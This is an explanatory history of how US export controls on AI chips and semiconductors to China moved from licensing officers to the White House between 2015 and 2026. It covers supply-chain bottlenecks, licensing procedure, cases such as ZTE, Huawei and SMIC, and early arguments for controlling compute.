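# How AI and Semiconductors Became a White House National Security Issue, 2015–2026

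## AI chips, computing power and the officials who control them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. AI chips are processors that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models, and the best known come from the Californian company Nvidia. Washington has restricted computer exports to its rivals since the Cold War. For most of that time the work was done by licensing officers, civil servants who compared a product's specifications with a list and asked who the buyer was. That was still broadly true of chips for China in 2015. By November 2026 cabinet members were arguing over Nvidia's Chinese sales in the Situation Room, the White House's secure conference suite, and then in front of the president in the Oval Office. The hardware and government procedure each explain part of that change.

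### What the chips do

The central processor in a laptop has a few powerful cores that handle a few tasks at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed for drawing images, has many weaker cores that all work at once. This design suits neural networks because training and running them both require a large number of identical matrix multiplications, which a GPU can divide among its cores, as Hwang explained in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Most AI chips are GPUs, though Google's Tensor Processing Units are even more specialized. *AI Chips*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described how AI chips gain speed on AI calculations by giving up performance on other kinds, which all of them do to varying degrees.

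One chip, or even a hundred, is too few to train the largest AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or single arithmetic steps. Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At that rate, one H100 would need about 16,000 years. A hundred thousand would need about two months, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

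Developers pay for more computing power (compute) because it has helped produce better models. Measures of a model's performance improve smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together, although its ability to do a particular task can improve suddenly. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers bought more chips to make up the difference.

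### Why governments reach for compute

An AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and a government that wants it back has little to seize. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues argued that chips are easier to control for four reasons. Large clusters can be detected because they use so much power; 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them.

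Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) objected in *Mind the Gap* that compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do, since developers have matched existing large models with much less of it. This objection seems stronger against rules that single out models by their training compute than against controls on chips. Most AI compute goes into running models rather than training them, so a country that is short of chips stays short even when training takes less compute.

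*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a harder objection to chip controls. The controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after the sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a barred customer from renting the same compute over the internet, but they do not provide any of these abilities. Whoever physically has the chip can control who uses it, and that may no longer be the approved buyer.

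### The supply chain

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. Its engineers, like those at other chip designers, use design software from a few suppliers, most of them American. Nvidia then sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design.

A foundry's most important equipment is its lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the other chipmaking equipment, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them.

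TSMC, in Taiwan, is the dominant foundry. In 2025 it earned 74 per cent of its wafer revenue from technologies at 7 nanometres and below, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). (The nanometre figure is a label for a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. It no longer measures any feature on the chip.) China's leading foundry, SMIC, has no access to EUV machines but has produced 7-nanometre chips by exposing each complex pattern in several passes on older equipment, which is less efficient.

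A fast processor is wasted if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory speeds up delivery by stacking layers of memory chips right beside the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts conventional memory at 25 gigabytes per second and high-bandwidth memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. TSMC usually joins the memory and processor in one package, and this step has also become a bottleneck.

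The finished chips go into data centres, most of which rent them out. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known in mid-2026, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to compare concentration in these markets. The index is the sum of the squares of each seller's market share, multiplied by 10,000, so a market with a single seller scores 10,000. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

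| Step | Who leads | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US) | 86% | not given |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany/US) | 74% together | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Most advanced foundry work | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% in Taiwan | not given |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
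| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% together | 1,410 |

The 92 per cent figure for Taiwan comes from 2021 research and may have changed, but the tightest bottlenecks are still in manufacturing, and several are outside the United States. To control chipmaking, the United States therefore needs either the cooperation of the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments or a legal way to apply its controls to their companies. China also controls a bottleneck. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

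### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send an item or technology to a given country, company or person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most controls on civilian technology.

An exporter first classifies the product. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a number and a technical description. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. The description for these chips includes a performance limit above which the licence requirement starts. An exporter who is unsure of the classification can ask BIS, which is supposed to answer within 14 days under its regulations. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the item's number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

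If it does, the exporter submits an application. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995), which is still in force with amendments, sets the timetable for reviewing it. BIS has nine days to refer the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If they disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce civil servant, decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of assistant-secretary rank vote within 11 days. The losing side has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of cabinet secretaries. The board votes within another 11 days, and a dissenting secretary then has five days to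 write to the president. These steps add up to 90 days, not counting time officials spend checking on a buyer or waiting for a foreign government's assurances.

Few export licence applications are escalated. About 1 per cent reached the Operating Committee, and 5 to 10 per cent of those went on to the Advisory Committee, according to Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021. That is five to ten in every 10,000 applications. Kim gave the figures in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, an article for Bass, Berry & Sims, the law firm Kim had since joined. The review board rarely met on a case.

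Defense asks whether an export would strengthen a foreign military, Energy whether it could help a nuclear weapons programme, and State how it fits relations with the destination country. Commerce runs the system and often raises the question of foreign availability, because if a Japanese firm sells the same item, a denial hurts the American exporter without keeping the item from the buyer. Some members of Congress believed in 2021 that Commerce used its position to ignore Defense. Kim, who ran the committee, denied it and wrote that the departments had been unanimous in the great majority of the chair's decisions, but the details of the meetings remain secret. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that limited consultation and poor information-sharing by BIS were compromising the integrity of the reviews.

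BIS can also restrict exports to particular companies. The Entity List names foreign organisations whose activities the government considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Controlled exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Listed organisations can try to evade this by buying through companies that are not on the list. In late 2025 BIS briefly extended the licence requirement to foreign affiliates at least 50 per cent owned by a listed party, which brought tens of thousands more companies under control, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026).

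The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology or equipment. Nearly all advanced foundries use American machines, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States. BIS applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and later widened it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule. It sends a company an "is-informed" letter saying that certain sales now need a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once. Officials can also withdraw such a requirement quickly in negotiations. In 2025 BIS told suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China. It withdrew the requirement that July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, according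 to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

### From BIS to the president

Individual applications go through the 90-day ladder. A new rule, or a new policy toward a country, normally goes through the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body and staff that coordinate the president's national security decisions. BIS staff work out an option and its technical limits. An NSC official then calls a meeting of officials of about assistant-secretary rank from the departments concerned. Issues they cannot settle go to the deputy secretaries, and then to the cabinet secretaries, who meet under the national security adviser, often in the Situation Room. Any issues still unsettled go to the president, ideally with the dissents attached. Presidents rename the committees in this interagency process and change their membership, and no law requires a president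 to use them.

Skipping a step is not illegal, and in an emergency it may be sensible. The main drawback is lost information. In the early meetings, an engineer from the Energy or Defense Department can point out that a proposed limit would miss the chip it was meant to restrict. Without those meetings, the president may hear only from the people who happen to be in the room, who may include someone selling the chips.

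After the White House makes a decision, Commerce must still write the rule or act on the licence. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, cited unnamed sources who said President Donald Trump had approved action three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up. A single official lower down can also delay licences. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, and its past heads rarely weighed in on individual applications. Its head under Trump, Jeffrey Kessler, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly all of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. By January 2026 processing times were the longest in more than 30 years, and Kessler's reviews are plausibly part of the reason.

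### Controls before 2015

In the 1970s the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers to the Soviet Union. A central worry was that the computers would be used to design nuclear weapons, and it remained one when attention moved to China. Officials came to define the controlled machines by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's 2002 report *Export Controls* described how presidents periodically changed the threshold because ordinary computers kept catching up with it.

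GAO's other *Export Controls* report of 2002 found that, for chipmaking equipment, the departments aimed in practice to keep China at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the most advanced production. They were not succeeding. China had been seven to ten years behind in 1986, but by 2001 it was only one generation behind, with its best factories making chips with features of 0.18 microns against 0.13 in the United States. Commerce, Defense and State replied that no such goal existed. GAO pointed out that a Commerce under secretary had described the practice in March 2001, and that Commerce's comments on the draft report described it again. GAO also found that the government had not since 1987 completed a study of what equipment China could buy from other countries. This mattered because no other member of the 33-country Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for coordinating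 such controls, regarded China's purchases of this equipment as a concern. In 2008 GAO reported that China was still one generation behind.

Specialists did this work, and it still allowed American firms to sell China a wide range of chips and machines until 2018.

Three questions apply to any chip decision in 2015 or since: how high in government it went, what reason officials gave, and who supplied the technical detail. In 2015, civil servants decided ordinary equipment licences, and disputed cases went no higher than the Operating Committee. When officials refused a licence, they usually said the item might help China's military. Specialists in Commerce, Defense, State and Energy supplied the technical detail, working from what the exporter had told them.

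## Decisions about single Chinese companies, 2015–2020

### Intel and the Tianhe supercomputers

In August 2014 the Commerce Department notified Intel that it would need a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for Chinese supercomputer projects. The buyer was Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel applied and Commerce refused, according to an Intel statement in CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects* reported that an Intel spokesman dated the refusal to late autumn 2014.

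At the time, the world's fastest computer was Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which ran on 80,000 Intel processors. China planned to install newer ones and raise its speed from 33 petaflops to more than 110, according to Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Intel's Xeon Phi was designed for parallel arithmetic and competed with Nvidia's GPUs, so it resembled today's AI chips.

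The government gave its reasons on 18 February 2015, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*. The new entries included three Chinese national supercomputing centres and the National University of Defense Technology, which had built Tianhe-2 and an earlier supercomputer. Officials said they believed the two computers were used for "nuclear explosive activities", and did not mention AI.

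An interagency group, the End-User Review Committee, made the decision. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, and they add a name by majority vote but need unanimity to remove one. They chose a fairly mild form of listing, under which the four Chinese bodies needed a licence for every controlled American item but officials would judge each application on its merits. In the same notice, seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, accused of helping the Haqqani Network, faced a presumption of denial. Inspur did not go on the list.

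The ban applied a Cold War export control to a new buyer, and like earlier controls, it risked encouraging the buyer to develop its own technology. CIO pointed out that China was already developing its own processors and that the ban might speed up that work. The university later upgraded Tianhe-2 with accelerator chips of its own design.

### Aixtron and Lattice

In this period, presidents first dealt with chips through company takeovers, largely because of how the law on foreign investment works. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that the Treasury chairs, reviews deals that would give a foreigner control of an American business. It can clear a deal or negotiate conditions, but only the president can prohibit one. Few cases reach the president. Kirkland & Ellis (2016), a law firm, estimated that CFIUS cleared about 60 per cent of cases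 within 30 days and most of the rest within another 45. Companies usually withdraw if they learn that CFIUS will recommend blocking their deal, so the president decides only the cases in which they refuse to.

Fujian Grand Chip, a Chinese investment fund, wanted to buy the German company Aixtron. Aixtron's machines deposit thin layers of semiconductor material, including gallium nitride, which is used in LEDs and military radar. On 2 December 2016, President Barack Obama prohibited the purchase of Aixtron's American business. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of a Controlling Interest in Aixtron SE* covered a California subsidiary and any assets or patents used in the United States. The Treasury cited the military applications of Aixtron's accumulated knowledge, to which the American subsidiary contributed, and the Chinese state money behind the bid.

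Obama had no power over the German part of the company. Germany had approved the sale but withdrew its approval in October, reportedly after CFIUS contacted the German government. American officials approached the Dutch government in the same way three years later.

The Treasury said the order was "specific to this transaction" and had no implications for other Chinese investment, according to AFP's *US moves to block Chinese purchase of German tech firm Aixtron* (2016). CFIUS's record that year partly supports this, since in August it had let a Chinese state company buy the seed and pesticide maker Syngenta for $43 billion.

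On 13 September 2017, President Donald Trump blocked a second chip deal, the purchase of Lattice Semiconductor by Canyon Bridge. Lattice, in Oregon, sells chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture. Canyon Bridge was a private equity firm with American headquarters and, reportedly, Chinese government funding. Jalinous, Mildorf and Schomig (2017), in *CFIUS*, valued the deal at $1.3 billion and counted it as only the fourth that any president had blocked under the statute. The White House gave four main reasons: the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's part in the deal, the integrity of the chip supply chain, and the US government's own use of Lattice products. Two presidents had now accepted very similar recommendations from the same committee, and AI was not among the stated reasons in either case.

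### The science advisers' report

Between the two orders, Obama's science advisers proposed something closer to a general policy. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside scientists and engineers, released its report on 6 January 2017, two weeks before Obama left office. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Paul Otellini, a former chief executive of Intel, led the working group, which included current or former heads of Qualcomm, GlobalFoundries and Applied Materials.

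PCAST's *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors* (2017) described a Chinese campaign to spend $150 billion over ten years on building a chip industry, partly by buying foreign companies. Chinese foundries were at least a generation and a half behind, but PCAST thought that trying to slow China down was the wrong main response, because controls could delay the spread of a technology but not stop it. Progress at the frontier was also slowing, which made the leader easier to catch. The number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every 30 months, up from every 18 to 24. PCAST concluded that the United States had to "win the race by running faster", through research funding, tax reform, skilled immigration and ambitious technical projects.

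They wanted officials to use export controls only for national security, because using them for economic ends could easily backfire, and to coordinate with allies, because acting alone was becoming less effective in a global industry. They also recommended that if China flooded markets to ruin American firms that the military relied on, officials should consider that when judging how dangerous a particular export or takeover was. With little change, the same reasoning could justify treating China's whole chip industry as a security threat.

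The advisers' table of uses for better chips listed AI among the fields that industry could be expected to fund itself, with occasional government help. This was a reasonable forecast of who would pay, but nothing in it suggested that AI would become the main reason for controlling chips. The advisers also noted that the three largest suppliers of chip-design software and two of the three largest equipment makers were American, but they did not propose using that position to cut China off. The Commerce Department welcomed the report and described a year of its own work with chip companies on Chinese trade practices.

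### ZTE

The next case involved ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, which had illegally shipped equipment to Iran and North Korea and lied to investigators about it. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to pay $1.19 billion and accepted a suspended seven-year "denial order", which would take effect if it broke the agreement.

On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the order. The Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) explained that BIS acted because ZTE had claimed to be disciplining the employees responsible but had paid them full bonuses. Commerce also said the action was unrelated to trade disputes. An assistant secretary at BIS can issue such an order, so the decision did not need the president's approval.

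A denial order bars a company from any transaction involving items subject to US export rules, and bars other firms from helping it take part in one. It is harsher than an Entity listing because nobody may apply for a licence in the ordinary way. ZTE depended on American parts, and by early May it had announced that its major operations had ceased, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

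On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because too many Chinese jobs were at stake, and that he had instructed Commerce to get it done (Bloomberg, 2018). According to Thompson Hine, he did this against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. In a tweet the next day, reproduced by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, he tied ZTE to "the larger trade deal" and to his relationship with Xi, contradicting what Commerce had said a month earlier.

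ZTE settled on 7 June, agreeing to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its management. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross stressed that the government could shut the company down again, according to Bloomberg's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money (Commerce Department, 2018).

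John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, later wrote in his memoir that Xi had suggested he would owe Trump a favour if the sanctions on ZTE eased, according to Zheng's *John Bolton book reveals 'Xi Jinping's personal appeals to Donald Trump'*. Capacity Media's *Re-election in 2020 shaped Trump's response to Huawei and ZTE* quotes Bolton as writing that Trump treated the matter "not as a policy issue to be resolved" but as a chance for personal gestures. Bolton had left on bad terms and had a book to sell, but Trump's own tweets establish his central point, that Trump treated a penalty for breaking sanctions as something to trade. Bolton's further claim, that Trump aimed to win farm votes in 2020, is harder to confirm. Good Authority, a political science site, saw no evidence that Trump had swapped the ZTE concessions for personal political advantage and thought it more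 likely that he wanted to keep China in the trade talks.

Trump bargained over export controls again in 2025, that time over Nvidia's chips. ZTE's near-collapse strengthened China's existing effort to replace imported chips. That effort had begun by 2015, and China's leaders redoubled it after the sanctions on ZTE and Huawei, according to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

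### Fujian Jinhua

The first major action against a Chinese chip manufacturer followed within months. On 29 October 2018, Commerce put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. The state-backed company was building a factory for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Commerce gave a partly economic reason, saying that Jinhua's output, probably based on American technology, would threaten the long-term survival of American suppliers to the military. Three days later, the Justice Department announced charges that Jinhua, its Taiwanese partner UMC and three individuals had conspired to steal trade secrets from Micron.

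The listing hurt Jinhua long before any trial, because American equipment makers pulled their engineers out and Jinhua could not finish its production line without them. UMC pleaded guilty to a reduced charge in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua fought the case, and in February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it, finding that prosecutors had not proved their allegations.

The acquittal did not take Jinhua off the Entity List. The review committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens American interests, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. Its members must also agree unanimously to remove a name. Commerce had based the listing on the harm Jinhua's factory could do to Micron's business, which did not depend on whether Jinhua was guilty of theft. But much of the public case for crippling the company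 rested on the theft allegation, which the government failed to prove.

### Huawei

Huawei was a far bigger target. It was the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment and a leading maker of phones. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed advanced chips, which TSMC manufactured. A congressional committee had called Huawei and ZTE security threats in 2012 because of their alleged ties to the Chinese government. By 2018 American officials worried most about 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, which they feared Huawei could help Beijing spy on or disrupt. American prosecutors separately alleged that Huawei had deceived banks to evade sanctions on Iran, and in December 2018 Canada arrested the company's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at their request.

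BIS put Huawei and dozens of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, citing the Iran case. The timing suggests other motives as well, since trade talks with China had just broken down and Trump signed an order the same week allowing the government to bar foreign telecommunications equipment from American networks.

Huawei's revenue rose by about 19 per cent in 2019, although officials had expected the listing to hurt the company badly. This was partly because BIS issued temporary licences to keep existing networks running, and because Trump, after meeting Xi in Osaka in June, said American companies could go on selling to Huawei. The rules on what counted as an American product also left a loophole.

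An Entity listing covers only items subject to US export rules, which include anything shipped from the United States. Products made abroad for a buyer in China were generally covered only if controlled American components made up more than 25 per cent of their value. A $100 device made abroad therefore needed a licence for sale to Huawei if it contained $30 of such components, but not if it contained $20. American chip companies with factories overseas quickly worked out which of their products were exempt. Micron halted its shipments to Huawei in May, decided that some of its products fell outside the rules, and had resumed selling those by June.

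The calculation of American content favoured HiSilicon's chips even more. TSMC made them in Taiwan with American machines, and engineers designed them with American software, but neither counted as American content because neither was a component of the chip. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the episode was humbling for the administration, with a "massive gap" between the pain officials had promised and the pain they inflicted.

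Closing the gap took a year, partly because the government was divided. In February 2020 Trump publicly complained that officials were using national security as an excuse to block sales. But on 15 May 2020 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, a change that covered every advanced foundry. A foundry abroad now needed a US licence to deliver a chip to Huawei if Huawei or HiSilicon had designed it and the foundry had made it with certain American equipment or software, however few American components it contained.

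The rule still let Huawei buy finished chips that another company had designed. BIS closed this loophole in August by extending the rule to any chip made with the listed American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale.

TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and made its last deliveries in September, giving up a customer that had brought in roughly a seventh of its revenue. Huawei stockpiled chips in the meantime. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold its budget phone brand, Honor. The rule also cut off Huawei's supply of Ascend processors, AI chips that TSMC had been making for it. The rule treated these the same as chips for phones or base stations.

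Officials learned that American equipment and design software gave them some control over chips that American firms neither made nor supplied parts for. Chris McGuire, then leading research for a congressional commission on AI, told The Wire China that the administration had shown it had the legal tools to cut China off. The Biden administration later applied those tools to China as a whole.

The Huawei rule was limited because a foundry can refuse Huawei's orders only if it knows they are Huawei's. This limit became apparent later, in October 2024, when news outlets reported that TSMC might have made chips for Huawei without realising it.

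### ASML's machine and SMIC

While lawyers were still working on Huawei, the administration also tried to stop ASML from shipping an EUV lithography tool to China. The Dutch government had licensed the shipment in 2018. The tool was worth about $150 million, and press reports identified the customer as SMIC. The Commerce Department checked whether the United States could forbid the sale itself, but the 25 per cent threshold was again an obstacle because the tool contained too little American content.

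The administration could then only try to persuade the Dutch government to block ASML's sale of an EUV tool to SMIC. According to a Reuters investigation published in January 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch, and White House officials raised the matter again when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited in July 2019. Soon after the visit, the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse. It never formally refused the sale, and neither government announced a restriction, but ASML has not delivered an EUV tool to China. The lapse may have mattered more than anything else in these years, because SMIC had no other supplier of EUV tools, whereas Huawei could look for another foundry.

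In September 2020 BIS sent is-informed letters to American suppliers, warning that goods sold to SMIC might end up with the Chinese military. On 18 December it added SMIC to the Entity List, citing evidence of the company's dealings with China's military industry. SMIC denied any military ties.

The terms of SMIC's listing resembled a technology control. BIS would presume denial of licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and would judge everything else case by case. The word "uniquely" weakened the restriction a good deal, because most chipmaking equipment can serve several manufacturing generations and a supplier could often argue that SMIC needed a machine for older chips. SMIC kept buying equipment, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

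### Was there a chip strategy?

Viewed from 2022, these decisions look like a campaign. Officials blocked purchases of chip companies, stopped a memory factory, cut off China's best chip designer from its foundry, and finally tried to hold back a foundry that might have replaced that supplier.

Some evidence from the time supports this reading. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) traces the change to the National Security Strategy of December 2017, in which the administration described China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify and control "emerging technologies". Nazak Nikakhtar, a Commerce official from 2018 to 2021 who for a time performed the duties of BIS's head, told GZERO Media (2024) that AI came to the forefront of export controls after that law. Nikakhtar was speaking six years later,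 when the importance of AI chips was widely recognised, but a BIS notice from November 2018 partly supports the claim. It asked the public which emerging technologies BIS should control and included AI chipsets among the candidates. By the end of 2020, however, BIS had adopted only one AI control, which covered a narrow kind of software for analysing satellite and aerial images.

The case that these decisions were separate responses, rather than parts of one plan, is stronger for the early years. Officials gave a different reason almost every time: nuclear weapons research, military know-how, supply-chain integrity, lies about bonuses, a threat to American memory makers, Iran. Stated reasons can be pretexts, and the Iran charge against Huawei probably did not explain the whole listing. But the ZTE and Jinhua cases started from particular alleged offences, and lawyers and investigators would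 have had a case against those companies whatever the government thought about chips. A government with a settled plan to weaken China's technology companies would also not have revived ZTE in exchange for goodwill in trade talks. Fortune (2020) reported Bolton's account that Trump also offered in 2019 to drop the criminal case against Huawei if that would help a trade deal.

The best evidence that these decisions were not part of an AI strategy is that the government did not stop the Chinese military from buying American AI chips. A study by Georgetown's CSET, later cited by CSIS, examined 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified American products. During those months, BIS was rewriting its rules to keep phone processors from Huawei.

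The ASML and SMIC cases are the hardest to explain as separate responses to individual companies. Nobody accused ASML's customer of breaking a law before Washington pressed the Dutch, and the 10-nanometre threshold in the SMIC listing was a level of technology, not an offence. By 2019, some White House and Commerce officials seem to have been trying to keep China from making advanced chips. Trump had not committed to that aim, and the officials had not yet turned it into a rule about AI. At the end of 2020, a Chinese internet company that was not on any US restriction list could still order Nvidia's newest AI chip, the A100, without a licence.

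## The researchers who proposed controlling AI chips, 2016–2021

While officials dealt with ZTE, Huawei and SMIC, a few researchers outside the government developed a more general case for controls, based on what AI developers need. When they started, few people in Washington worked on both AI policy and chip policy.

### AI policy without chips

In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Hwang pointed out in 2018 that the report mentioned computing power only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress. A companion research plan prioritized better hardware, but only because faster chips would help AI advance. Hwang found much the same in reports from the European Union and civil society groups.

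The Obama administration worried about hardware for other reasons. In 2015 it launched the National Strategic Computing Initiative to protect the American lead in supercomputers. The following year, experts convened by the National Security Agency and the Energy Department warned that the country could lose that lead. John Holdren oversaw both the AI report and the science advisers' chip report, which came out three months later, but the advisers treated AI as one use of chips among many.

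The Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to use machine learning to identify objects in drone video. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, told the team in its founding memo to find out what computers it would need, a procurement question. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Maven came up in later debates about export controls mostly because of that dispute. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, cited Maven as a sign of how strained relations between Silicon Valley and the government already were, and warned that controls on AI software could make them worse.

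Writers on national security also thought of AI as software. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that "AI is software—not hardware." It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so many countries would develop it at once and a two-sided arms race was unlikely. That may be right about the software, but it leaves out the hardware that the software needs.

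In its AI plan of July 2017, China's State Council had already named the lack of high-end chips as one reason the country lagged. According to Hwang, the industry ministry then set a 2020 target of chips that could do 128 trillion operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's best chip in 2017.

### The argument for computing power

Hwang, then affiliated with the MIT Media Lab, started from what a government can practically control. He argued, much as Sastry and colleagues would six years later, that AI methods, software and skills spread easily, while chips come from a few companies with enormous fixed factories. In 2016 TSMC had 59 per cent of the foundry market, and in late 2017 Nvidia had about 73 per cent of the GPU market. Hwang concluded that countries competing over AI would largely end up competing over this supply chain, which would make Taiwan's trade and investment policy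 more important.

He also expected computing power to become more important as researchers learned to substitute it for data. For example, a program can learn a game by playing against itself, and a robot arm can practise in a simulation. Both methods need more computing power but fewer examples from the real world.

Hwang warned that researchers were looking for ways to train models on fewer examples, which might reduce the need for chips, and that fear of losing access to chips could push them to look harder. He named export controls among the tools governments would use, but did not propose a particular control.

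In May 2018 researchers at OpenAI, then a small laboratory, measured how fast the demand for computing power was growing. Their unit in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* was the petaflop/s-day, or one petaflop kept up for a day, which comes to about 10²⁰ operations. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current AI boom in 2012, trained for five or six days on two GPUs, each rated at 0.00158 petaflops. The researchers assumed that the chips did useful work a third of the time, which gives:

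2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

They also counted AlexNet's operations directly and got 0.0054, so the two methods agreed well. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 300,000 times as much. That is 18 doublings in little more than five years, or one every 3.4 months. (The original figure was 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.) If computing power had doubled every 18 months, as under Moore's law, it would have grown only twelvefold. Most of the increase came from developers paying to use more chips at once.

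The OpenAI researchers called computing power "unusually quantifiable" compared with data and algorithmic ideas. This proved useful for export controls, because a licensing officer needs something to measure. The researchers themselves advised policymakers to consider giving academic AI researchers more money.

The 3.4-month doubling trend did not last. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had continued, it would have taken about 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. Over the longer period since 2010, the doubling time has been about six months. The slower rate only slightly weakens Hwang's argument, because a developer whose computing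 needs grow fourfold every year still has to buy many chips.

Ben Buchanan put the argument into a form that officials could remember. In his August 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, he summed up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided the subject into those three inputs, and Buchanan's contribution was to use them to compare countries.

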